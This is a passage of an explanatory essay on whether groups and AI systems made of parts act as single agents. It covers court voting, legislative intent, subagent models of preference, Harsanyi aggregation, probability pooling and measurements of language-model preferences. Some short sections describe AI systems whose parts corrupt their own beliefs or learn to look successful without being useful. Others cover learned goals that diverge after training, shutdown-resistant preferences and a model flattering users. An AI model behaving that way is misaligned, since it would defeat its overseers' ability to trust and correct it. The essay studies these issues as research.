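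Dietrich and List then prove a result similar to the earlier impossibility theorem. Suppose a court's rule must work for every combination of opinions, always give complete and consistent judgments, and be able to come out either way on each question. For questions connected like these, the only such rule that nobody can manipulate is to let one judge decide everything. Voting only on the verdict also prevents manipulation, but then the court reaches no view about the contract or the breach.

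The theorem concerns opportunities to manipulate, which judges may not want to use. Voting on premises is safe from manipulation if each judge cares only about getting the premises right, because a dishonest vote on the contract can only move the court's finding on it further from what the judge believes. Judges might care about the premises if the finding will be a precedent in later cases.

If the judges care only about the verdict, voting on premises achieves much less. A judge who favours liability does best to vote yes on both premises, and one who opposes it does best to vote no on both. Each premise then passes only if most judges favour liability, so the verdict is the same as if they had voted on it directly. In the example, judges 2 and 3 reject both premises, so the court finds no contract and no breach. These findings are consistent, but two of the three judges believe there was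 a contract and two believe there was a breach. A lawyer who relied on the findings to predict the next case could easily be wrong.

Misreporting does not prove that the judges have conflicting interests. Dietrich and List point out that a person can believe something without wanting a group to accept it. The owner of an oil company may believe that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but want a committee to deny it, because he would otherwise pay more tax. He would still answer dishonestly if he had sole control of the committee.

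Judge 2, by contrast, might want the correct verdict, believe that there was no breach, and vote against the contract to stop the other judges from making a mistake. A judge who favoured the defendant would vote the same way. New evidence that convinced judge 2 there was a breach could reveal which motive was at work, because only a judge who wanted the correct verdict would then start voting for liability.

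### Whether Congress has intentions

Courts often interpret a law by asking what the legislature was trying to achieve. In 1992 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued that this makes little sense for the United States Congress, because Congress is a "they", not an "it". He called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression" (quoted in Collins and Tan, *Legislative Intent and Agency*, 2024). Members who vote for the same bill may have different reasons, and their bargains and tactical votes can hide those reasons. Which bill passes may also depend on the order in which Congress considers the alternatives.

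Suppose that 60 of 100 senators vote to subsidise ethanol, 25 of them to help domestic farmers and 35 to reduce oil imports. A court later must decide whether the subsidy covers ethanol made from imported maize. The 25 would say no and the 35 would say yes, so most of the senators who passed the law would include it. But if the 40 opponents want the subsidy to be as small as possible, 65 of all 100 senators would exclude it.

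Tan (2024) argues in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* that a legislature's intent is whatever a large enough share of its members intended. On this view, what the legislature intended depends on whether members who opposed the law are counted. Even an opinion that every member holds might not belong to the group. Collins and Tan observe that a university does not hold a political view just because everyone who works there does.

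List and Pettit's account supports Shepsle's conclusion about many statutes but not the general argument from disagreement. The three judges also disagree, yet a procedure can give them a consistent view. Congress may lack one because it votes on the text of a bill and need not vote on the reasons for it. In the ethanol case, the Senate never decided whether the subsidy was for farmers or for reducing oil imports, so it left no premise from which a court could derive an answer about imported maize.

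In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) also thinks Shepsle reached roughly the right conclusion for the wrong reason. If a company's chief lawyer intends to settle a lawsuit, we can say that the company intends to settle, even if nobody else in the company has heard of the suit, because its members intend to leave legal strategy to the lawyer. Members of Congress have no shared intention to treat a bill's sponsors as authorities on what it means. Congress also has no way to reconcile the intentions of the committee that drafted a bill with those of members who later amended it.

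Collins and Tan are more willing to treat the legislature as an agent. They think the intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits with everything else the legislature has committed itself to through its procedures, whatever its current members think. On their view, an agent needs some tendency to make its commitments more coherent, but they do not say how strong that tendency must be. This makes their claim hard to test on a legislature that resolves only some of its contradictions.

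Procedures can make a group's choices predictable without giving it a view of its own. Shepsle developed the idea of a "structure-induced equilibrium", a stable outcome that depends on the rules for making choices. For example, in a simple election where voters' preferences lie along a line, both candidates move to the middle voter's position. Shepsle also discusses the possibility that rules are simply the ways the players want to play. If so, a legislature's procedures will keep its decisions consistent only as long as enough members want to keep the procedures.

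Attributing goals to Congress can still be useful. Doerfler's example is the War Powers Resolution, which requires a president to stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days, with exceptions that include when Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this lets a president fight a new war indefinitely, because readers know the law was meant to limit what a president can do without Congress. Doerfler considers this intention a useful fiction and recommends reading a statute as if one person had written it.

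The fiction works here because supporters of the resolution could disagree about much else and still agree about the 1941 declaration. It gives no clear answer about the imported maize because supporters of that law had reasons that lead to different answers. Manning (2015) notes that otherwise opposed schools of legal interpretation agree that, in a hard case, judges cannot expect to discover what Congress decided about the disputed issue.

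### What a court's goal can predict

If we assume that the three judges' court aims to apply contract law correctly, we can predict that it will ask about the contract and the breach, and that it will rule for the claimant if the evidence for both is overwhelming. But this assumption is not enough to predict the verdict in the disputed case, because the same judges with the same opinions can reach either verdict, depending on which voting procedure they use.

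Suppose the court has already decided two related cases. In one, the contract had the same wording as the present one and the defendant admitted breaching it, so judges 1 and 2 ruled for the claimant. In the other, nobody disputed the contract and the defendant had behaved as the present defendant did, so judges 1 and 3 ruled for the claimant. A lawyer who treated the court as a single agent would infer that it considers such contracts valid and such behaviour a breach, and would expect the present defendant to lose. She would be right if the judges vote honestly on the premises, but wrong if they vote on the verdict.

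This kind of prediction is safer when the judges can be arranged in a single line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. List and Pettit describe a theorem of List's showing that, if the number of judges is odd, the majority then always agrees with the judge in the middle, so its judgments are as consistent as that judge's.

The three judges in the example cannot line up in this way. Each disagrees with the other two on one question, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. If judge 3 rejected both the contract and the breach, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the court would agree with judge 2 on every question.

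Suppose nine judges are ranked from most to least willing to exclude evidence from improper police searches. If the fifth judge is strict, "the court wants to rein in the police" is a good guide to its decisions on searches. Replacing the strictest judge with an even stricter one would not change those decisions. But if the fifth judge retires and the new judge is the most lenient on the court, the former sixth judge becomes the middle one. The court may then start admitting evidence it used to exclude, although none of the eight remaining judges has changed their mind.

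## Formal models of agents made of subagents

The parts of a mind or a neural network are harder to identify than the spouses in a marriage or the judges on a court, and an observer may see only the system's choices. Several researchers have therefore started by assuming that a system consists of subagents, which are parts with goals of their own, and then worked out how the whole would choose.

### A committee that chooses pizza

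In *Why Subagents?* (2019), AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a pizza eater who will swap a plain cheese pizza for one with pepperoni or one with mushrooms, and any of these for a pizza with both. But she won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

Two subagents are enough to produce this behaviour. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms, and each vetoes any swap that lowers its own utility.

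| Pizza | Pepperoni subagent | Mushroom subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If she has a plain pizza and someone offers pepperoni, the pepperoni subagent gains and the other loses nothing, so she accepts. If she is then offered mushroom, the pepperoni subagent would fall from 1 to 0, so it vetoes the swap. If she is offered both toppings instead, neither subagent objects. If mushroom had been offered first, she would have kept it when offered pepperoni.

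No utility function over the pizzas describes these choices well. If pepperoni had the higher number, she would give up mushroom to get it, and vice versa. Giving them the same number, and adding that she never swaps between equals, works for these four pizzas but fails once an offer includes something extra. Suppose both subagents would slightly like a free drink. If she has mushroom, she will swap it for mushroom with a drink. If she has pepperoni, she will refuse mushroom with or without a drink, because a drink does not make up for losing the pepperoni. We would then have to give pepperoni the same number as both mushroom alone and mushroom with a drink, but those two must have different numbers because she swaps one for the other.

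Economists call preferences like hers incomplete. A standard argument against inconsistent preferences is that other people can exploit them. Someone who would pay to swap mushroom for pepperoni, pepperoni for anchovy and anchovy for mushroom would end up with the original pizza and less money. Wentworth's chooser cannot be exploited this way if either of her subagents minds losing money, because every swap she accepts leaves both subagents at least as well off as before.

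Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The minimum number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, and it is two in the pizza example.

His main application is to financial markets. The assets a market holds as a whole depend on how wealth is divided among its traders, who never agree simply to redistribute it. Two markets with the same traders and prices can therefore hold different assets because different traders became rich earlier, much as a couple's spending can depend on who earns more.

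### Agreeing in advance

Four years later Wentworth changed his mind. With David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he argues that subagents with vetoes do lose something, because they miss deals that would benefit them all. In their example the two of them share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
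| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David receive a few randomly chosen offers of other pizzas and swap only if both prefer the new one. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up that veto, some evenings that would have ended with mushroom would end with anchovy, and some that would have ended with anchovy would end with pepperoni. When the two changes are equally common, they replace mushroom with pepperoni overall, which both prefer.

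The two kinds of offer may not be equally common. Suppose that on 10 of the next 100 evenings the last offer will be anchovy when they have mushroom, and on 40 it will be pepperoni when they have anchovy. If both gave up their vetoes, David would gain 2 on each of the 10 evenings and lose 1 on each of the 40, so he would refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which John always gives up his veto and David has a one-in-four chance of having to give up his. On average, ten evenings then change from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, and each man expects to gain 10 in total.

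Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents have an incentive to keep making such deals until a single utility function describes the whole group. They acknowledge that the argument needs several assumptions. The subagents must think ahead when they sign a deal, although in the model they ignore the future when they trade. They must agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no odds that both accept, though bets between them might help. They must also agree on which of several good deals to choose.

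The agreement has to be binding too. If David wins the draw and keeps his veto, John has given up his own for nothing and now expects to lose 10, so he wants his veto back. Secrecy can also prevent deals. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every mutually beneficial trade without an outside subsidy. Most economists deny that a single utility function describes real markets. Wentworth and Lorell reply that, in that case, somebody could make money by arranging the missing deals. But the deals may be missing because these conditions are hard to meet.

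The philosopher Elliott Thornley raises a different objection. He has proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences to make them easier to shut down, which would not work for long if such systems tended to complete their preferences. In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, he offers a rule for choosing without complete preferences. The agent rejects a plan if another available plan is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one, and picks arbitrarily among the rest. If it foresees that it can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, it won't keep the mushroom, because it knows it could have pepperoni instead. It makes the first swap, and may then stop at anchovy, which David likes better than pepperoni. Its preferences stay incomplete throughout.

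A chooser that can't foresee the offers may miss out on the pepperoni, but it won't know this and so has no reason to change. Thornley concludes that Wentworth and Lorell's argument applies when something that looks ahead, such as a designer, shapes a chooser that does not. He admits an unsolved problem with his own proposal, which is that an agent with incomplete preferences may have no reason to keep them incomplete.

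### Harsanyi's theorem

If the members of a group do settle on complete preferences, a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 restricts what those preferences can be. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities, and it makes three assumptions:

- Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
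- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The last assumption is a version of the Pareto principle, and *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi used this version. From these assumptions he proved that the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant. If the group must also prefer anything that some members prefer and none opposes, the weights can all be positive.

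A small example shows why. Carla and Dev are planning a holiday together.

| | Carla | Dev | The pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Mountains | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| City | 40 | 50 | 44 |

The pair can value the sea and the mountains as they like, but those two values determine the value of the city. A lottery with a 40 per cent chance of the sea, a 50 per cent chance of the mountains and a 10 per cent chance of staying at home is worth 40 to Carla and 50 to Dev, the same as the city. Both are indifferent between the lottery and the city, so the pair must be too. With the sea at 60 and the mountains at 40, the city is therefore worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.5 × 40, or 44, to the pair. This equals 0.6 times Carla's utility for the city plus 0.4 times Dev's.

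If the pair valued the city at 30 instead, it would sometimes choose an option that Carla and Dev both like less. A lottery with a 39 per cent chance of the sea and a 49 per cent chance of the mountains is worth 43 to the pair, so the pair would choose it over the city, even though Carla and Dev would both rather have the city.

Real groups may not meet the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. For example, couples whose weights change with their earnings do not have the fixed weights it requires. Some people also reject the second assumption. If Carla and Dev had equal weights, the pair would value the sea, the mountains and a coin toss between the two equally, although the toss may seem fairer. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, among others, argues that a bargain between agents need not follow expected utility.

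Later results relax the assumptions. Nascimento's *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a group violates the Pareto principle by a small amount, its utility function differs from a weighted sum by at most half that amount. Such a nearly unified group can therefore be treated as if it had fixed weights, with a known limit on the error. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon's *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* extends the theorem to groups that use a set of weightings instead of a single one. The pizza chooser is a simple case. She uses two weightings, one with all the weight on the pepperoni subagent and one with all the weight on the mushroom subagent, and accepts a swap only if it does no harm under either.

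### When members also disagree about the facts

In Harsanyi's lotteries, everyone accepts the same probabilities. When people disagree about probabilities, they can still agree on a choice. In an example that Qu recounts from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two men agree to fight a duel because each expects to win.

Suppose two men are considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −2 and walking away at 0, and each believes he has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the duel and prefers to fight. A single agent that gave the two men's payoffs equal weight would get half of 1 − 2, or −0.5, whoever won, so it would prefer walking away regardless of its beliefs about who would win.

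The pair could respect the men's unanimous preference only by giving one man more than two-thirds of the weight and also putting his chance of winning above two-thirds. Other assumptions restrict the pair further. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) that, if the members' beliefs and values differ enough, a group that has its own probabilities, maximises expected utility and follows a weak Pareto principle must adopt one member's preferences. Under a stronger Pareto principle no solution exists, because the group would also have to take the other members' preferences into account whenever that member was indifferent.

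Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied groups that derive their beliefs only from the members' beliefs and their values only from the members' values. They found that even with this separation, a group that respects unanimous beliefs and always makes Pareto efficient choices must adopt the beliefs of one member.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016), Mongin argues for giving up the Pareto principle in such cases. He calls the duellists' unanimity spurious, since they agree about what to do only because they disagree about both the facts and the result they want. This seems right for the duel, where at least one man must be overconfident. But it means that a group can have consistent goals and beliefs only by sometimes overruling all its members, which a court that votes on the premises can also do. This also weakens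 Wentworth and Lorell's argument, since subagents with different beliefs may never agree to become a single utility maximiser.

### Members as probability distributions

Neural networks often produce probabilities, so *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) models each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model might produce. A subagent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The paper uses this measure because training usually raises the log-probability a network gives its training data.

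The members combine by a weighted average of their logarithms, a rule called logarithmic pooling. If member i has weight βᵢ and the weights add up to 1, the combined probability of an outcome o is

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many neural networks end by adding up scores and converting the totals into probabilities, which has the same effect.

To find out whether a member benefits from belonging to the group, Lee and colleagues calculate its average utility in two ways. They first draw outcomes from the member's own distribution and then from the combined one. The member benefits if the second average is at least as high:

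Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) ≥ Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o).

A member can gain from being in a group because its own distribution includes outcomes it considers unlikely and therefore values little. It is better off if the group produces the outcomes it values most more often than the member would alone.

With only two outcomes, two members with different distributions can never both benefit from being combined. If one gives outcome A an 80 per cent chance and the other gives it 60 per cent, the equally weighted combination gives it about 71 per cent. Both members favour A, but the combination gives it a lower probability than the first member did. If the members favour different outcomes, the combination gives each member's favourite a lower probability than that member did.

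With three or more outcomes, all the members can benefit. The following example has two equally weighted members.

| Outcome | Member 1 | Member 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 91.8% |
| B | 8% | 2% | 4.1% |
| C | 2% | 8% | 4.1% |

Compared with member 1 acting alone, the group moves about 1.8 percentage points of probability from B to A, member 1's favourite, and about 2.1 points from B to C, its least favourite. The difference in log-probability is much larger between A and B than between B and C, so the gain outweighs the loss, and member 1's average utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360. Member 2 gains the same amount. Both benefit because they share a strong favourite and disagree only about unlikely alternatives.

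Lee and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the group averages the probabilities instead of their logarithms. Averaging the probabilities is like choosing a member at random and letting it decide. In the example, A stays at 90 per cent and B and C get 5 per cent each, so both members lose. Whenever the members' probabilities differ, their gains, multiplied by their weights, add up to less than zero, so at least one member must lose.

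Logarithmic pooling does not always help either. Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member. They also prove that a member can benefit from joining a group while one of that member's own subagents loses. For example, a person might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of her that wants to sleep loses out.

The weakest assumption is that probability measures preference. A forecaster who gives rain a 90 per cent chance may not want rain. Lee and colleagues borrow the idea that agents predict the outcomes they try to bring about. This is more plausible for a system that produces the outcomes itself. Even then, a member may choose B 8 per cent of the time for the sake of variety, and the test would still count it as better off in a group that always chose A.

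### Whether behaviour reveals the parts

Lee and colleagues also prove that any agent in their model can be split into any number of subagents, all different from one another and from the whole. For two equally weighted subagents, the proof multiplies each of the whole agent's probabilities by any positive number to get the first subagent, and divides by the same numbers to get the second. Both sets of probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. When the two subagents combine, these changes cancel, giving the original agent's probabilities.

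An agent that chooses A or B with equal probability could consist of one subagent that gives A a 60 per cent chance and another that gives it 40 per cent. Its subagents could also give A 99 per cent and 1 per cent, or it could have no subagents at all. Someone who sees only the agent's choices cannot tell whether the conflict inside it is mild, extreme or absent.

The test of benefit, which is based on the idea that real parts should gain from staying together, does not identify a single way to split the agent in the three-outcome example. The combined distribution in the table could also come from two members that both give A about 91.2 per cent and give the other outcomes about 6.1 and 2.7 per cent, in opposite orders, and both of these members benefit too. For the two-outcome agent, the test rules out every split into different subagents.

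The theorem applies equally to every system, so it cannot be used to determine how many parts a system really has. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the components in their model need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained network. Wentworth's committee model has the same limitation. The pizza chooser behaves as if she had two subagents, but she may not actually have them.

Changing the parts would provide better evidence. If a researcher switched off a component that seemed to favour B, the agent should go from choosing A half the time to choosing it 60 per cent of the time under the first split, or 99 per cent under the second. But the researcher would need a way to find a component that can be switched off separately, and the mathematics does not provide one.

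### Coalitions and hierarchies

Richard Ngo, one of the authors of the pooling theory, had earlier described in *Coalitional agency* (2024) how an agent's goals might change as it becomes more intelligent. One possibility is that it simplifies them until only a single goal is left. Ngo thinks its existing goals might prevent this. He proposes three assumptions:

- An agent's goals act like subagents that understand their situation and try to preserve themselves.
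- The agent also has a goal of making its goals more systematic, and this goal bargains with the others.
- Outside incentives do not dictate the agent's behaviour, but they affect how strong each goal's bargaining position is.

On this view, an agent's early goals can keep some influence long after it develops more sophisticated ones. Ngo compares this to his own childhood goals, which still affect what he does, and to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and still balances states' rights against central power.

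Ngo himself raises objections to each assumption. Even whole AI systems may not understand their situation very well, so the assumption that their goals do is speculative. An AI system may also have no control over how training changes it, although it might gain some by choosing its training data. And nothing obvious would make the subagents keep their agreements, especially when an early version of an agent made a promise that a later, wiser version regrets.

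Ngo answers the last objection by arguing that an agent which breaks its past promises has little reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now. This gives the agent some reason to keep its past promises, but not a decisive one, because its future self might keep or break promises whatever it does today. John faces the same temptation to break a promise after he loses the draw. Ngo calls his account speculative and vague, and it does not yet make testable predictions.

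In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit seeks a more general theory. He considers systems such as companies, where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents in the sense of Dennett's intentional stance. The theory should describe the whole and the parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that the whole could in turn be part of something larger. An account in which agents vote and produce a contract does not qualify, because a contract is not an agent. The theory should also describe conflict between levels, as when a company gains power at its employees' expense or tries to make them more loyal.

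The pooling theory meets the first requirement, because combining distributions gives another distribution. It does much less well on the second, because its members have preferences about outcomes but no explicit aims about one another, and the pooling rule does not describe a whole that tries to change its parts.

In a review of Kulveit's essay, one reader suggests a test for whether a group has a goal of its own. We can attribute a goal to a decision if, under some beliefs and some utility function, it would be better than every other decision. For example, suppose two players can each show heads, show tails or toss a fair coin, and both choose to toss. We can explain either player's choice by a goal, for instance that she wants to match the other coin and believes the other player would predict and avoid any fixed choice. But no goal explains the pair's decision, because tossing both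 coins produces each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, which can never be better for the pair than choosing the best of the four. If both players showed heads, we could attribute a shared goal to them, such as getting two heads.

This test is stricter than ordinary usage, since the players might have agreed to toss coins to be fair. But it clearly shows how two agents can fail to form a single agent.

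### Parts at cross purposes

Ngo and Kulveit think an agent might manage conflict between its parts well, while Abram Demski and Garrabrant see such conflict mainly as a design fault to avoid. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "subsystem alignment" for the problem of building one agent from parts that do not work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an imaginary agent with two subsystems. One tries to form accurate beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs to judge how well it is achieving the agent's goals. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, corrupting the beliefs may be easier for it than achieving the goals. The design works only while the two are about equally capable, just as the temperature of a room with a heater and a cooler depends on which is stronger. They therefore want designs that still work when one part becomes much more powerful than another.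 They admit that real belief-forming and decision-making systems are not such clearly separate agents.

A designer might end up with conflicting parts because large tasks have to be divided. A part that builds stairs, for example, may pursue stairs at the expense of the house. The designer could avoid this by giving every part the full goal, but then each part would face the whole problem again. A part with a simpler target may learn to look successful without being useful.

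Conflict can also arise without anyone designing it. Machine learning searches through a huge number of possible programs for one that performs well, and the program it finds may pursue a goal of its own. That goal only has to produce good results during training, so it can differ from what the designers wanted and lead to different behaviour after training. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproduction but produced animals that want many other things.

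### Whether subagents improve predictions

Critics of these theories object that talk of subagents rarely helps predict anything. They argue that the human mind is a poor example of a group of agents, and that the idea appeals more to computer scientists than to neuroscientists. They expect AI systems to have components with different abilities and tendencies, but think calling those components agents would add nothing. A related objection is that a single agent could choose to take other agents' views into account, so it need not be built as a coalition.

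One reply compares subagents to companies. An economist could describe a company as a large number of separate agreements between individuals, but it is easier to talk about the company's employment policy, and an economist who looked only at the agreements might miss the political battles over that policy. This is a good reason to use more than one level of description, but it assumes that we already know the parts are agents, as we do with employees.

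Kulveit would reply, in part, that he wants a theory for another purpose, which is to describe what it would mean for an agent to treat its parts fairly, or for its values to change in a way we would accept. A theory could help with that before it could predict any particular mind's behaviour. But to be useful, it would still have to apply to real AI systems, and the critics doubt that the parts of those systems have goals at all.

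Modeling someone as a group of subagents can improve predictions when it helps us work out which changes to a choice will matter. The pizza chooser might refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom because she has two subagents with vetoes, or because she has one set of tastes and a mild dislike of change. To test this, we could first check that she likes extra mushrooms when she already has a mushroom pizza, then offer to swap her pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one with more and more mushrooms. A large enough improvement should persuade her if she merely dislikes change. If she has two subagents, she will refuse however many mushrooms we add, but she might accept if we include a few slices of pepperoni on the side.

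## A single language model with several trained goals

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants train a single model for several goals, which may include helping users, telling them the truth, refusing dangerous requests and finishing long programming jobs. These goals usually agree, but when a user wants praise for a bad business plan, pleasing him conflicts with telling him the truth. A language model is one program with no obvious members like the bees in a hive or the judges on a court, but it could still fail to act as one agent if its trained goals conflict.

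### Shea's condition for AI agents

People who work on AI often call a system an agent if it can pursue and achieve goals. Nicholas Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that an agent's goals must also fit together to some extent. He notes that Dennett's intentional stance already requires this coherence, and that biologists assume it when they treat an organism as a rational agent.

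Whether we have to add the requirement depends on how we decide that a system has goals. We could judge by behaviour alone, in which case a cleaning robot has the goal of charging its battery if it reliably ends up at the charger, wherever it starts and whatever is in the way. Shea calls this outcome-directedness. We could instead judge by how the system works inside. The robot then has the goal if some internal state represents a charged battery and the robot uses that state to work out what to do. Shea calls this goal-directedness.

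The first approach already requires coherence. If the robot drove halfway to the charger, turned back to sweep, and then turned round again, it would not reliably reach any outcome, so an observer would have no grounds for attributing a goal to it. But an engineer who examined the robot's internals might find representations of a charged battery and a clean floor, each of which produces excellent plans when it is in control. The robot would then have two real goals by the second approach, even though its battery would run out before it reached the charger. An account of agency based on internal representations therefore has to add coherence as a separate condition.

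Two published accounts of agency do not list coherence among a system's goals as a criterion. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, judges a system by its goal-directedness, autonomy, effect on its surroundings, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities, from representing the environment to acting without outside control. One is assigning expected values to the available actions and choosing between them on that basis, which would keep a system's goals in balance if they all fed into one set of values. Shea accepts that sophisticated ways of choosing tend to bring some coherence with them. But a system could calculate values correctly on two occasions an hour apart and give its goals quite different weights each time.

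Shea's example is a man at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' respect. He avoids gorging himself because they would think less of him. His goals conflict, but this doesn't threaten his agency as long as he weighs one against the other in a fairly stable way. Suppose instead that he takes an enormous plateful in front of everyone and then, embarrassed, puts it back untouched. He has lost some respect and is still hungry, even though he might have calculated correctly at each moment how to get what he then wanted most.

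Shea thinks this danger grows as a system's control over its behaviour becomes more complex. A thermostat with one heater cannot undermine itself. The number of pairs of goals that might clash rises from one in a system with two goals to 45 in a system with ten. A system that can plan weeks ahead also has more opportunities to undo what it did earlier. An engineer who improves only the planning may make the system better at both pursuing each goal and reversing its own work. Shea concludes that engineers who want to build agents will have to design or train them to keep their goals in balance.

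### Less of an agent, or only a less effective one

One could reply that an incoherent system is just a bad agent. Part of Shea's argument is open to this reply, because he says that a system without stable trade-offs is less able to achieve any of its goals. A system can be bad at achieving its goals and still be an agent, just as a beginner at chess is trying to win even though she plays badly.

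Two chess programs may both lose every game to a decent opponent. The first always plays to win but looks only one move ahead. The second looks ten moves ahead but chooses the best move on its odd turns and the worst on its even turns. If we say the first program wants to win, we can predict that it will take an undefended queen and will win more often if we let it look further ahead. The second will leave the queen alone half the time. Letting it look further ahead would improve its good moves but make its bad moves worse, so we have no reason to expect it to win more often.

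We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by adding ability, which brings a weak agent closer to its goal but may only make a divided one better at undoing its own work. So Shea is right that incoherence can make a system less of an agent, not just less successful. We could still predict every move of the second program by assuming two players with opposite goals who take turns, but we couldn't explain those moves as the actions of one agent. We lose the same explanation for a couple whose spending depends on their relative earnings.

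Few real systems alternate so neatly, and Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree. More effective systems are also not necessarily more coherent. One contributor to an online discussion of coherence in AI systems points out that a very able system might tolerate a good deal of conflict between its goals, because removing the conflict takes effort that it could put into pursuing them. It could then outcompete a more coherent but less able system, so an AI system's incoherence does not show that it is harmless.

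### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

If a model weighs its goals in a stable way, its choices should fit a single utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the outcomes in both orders to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

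To allow for some inconsistency, they gave each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. The range follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so 500 means and 500 variances can't be made to fit just any set of choices. A good fit is therefore informative. The researchers asked only about the pairs that they expected to tell them most.

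They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a first outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. If a model chose at random between each pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. In the largest models the figure was below 1 per cent. Larger models were also more decisive, and more consistent when the researchers presented the same comparison in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems, which become more coherent as models grow.

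This is good evidence that large models do not pick their answers haphazardly, but weaker evidence that each has one stable goal, partly because averaging over presentations can hide instability. A model that always chose the outcome listed first would choose each outcome half the time, and the method would record it as indifferent. If a model preferred the parrot under one wording and rejected it under another, the average would be a steady number that described neither answer. Mazeika and colleagues average because choices can depend on the question's framing. The experiments with decoy nests used a more relevant test, checking whether an irrelevant change altered the choice between the same two options.

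The question format also hides incomplete preferences like those of Wentworth's pizza eater. If she had to answer "A" or "B", she would pick a topping, and her answers would not show that she refuses to swap. To look for such preferences in a language model, a researcher could tell it that it already has one outcome, offer it another, and then add a small bonus to the offer.

The questions also measure stated preferences, and a model could rank honesty above pleasing people every time and still flatter its users. But Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model so that its choices matched those of a citizens' assembly, and found that this reduced its political bias in new situations as well. So training can at least change the preferences they measured, and the change carries over to new questions.

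Even a perfect fit would not show that a model has only one goal, because several goals combined in fixed proportions would fit equally well. The difference hardly matters for predicting what the model will do.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model can give different answers to the same question. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because its variation was among the largest they found. They mainly wanted to know whether a model fails in the same way each time, as if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time.

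To find out, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one. Variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if the results are right on average and all of the error is scatter.

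The arithmetic is simplest for programming tasks, which were marked with automatic tests. For example, a model might attempt a task 30 times, scoring 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure.

| Passes in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

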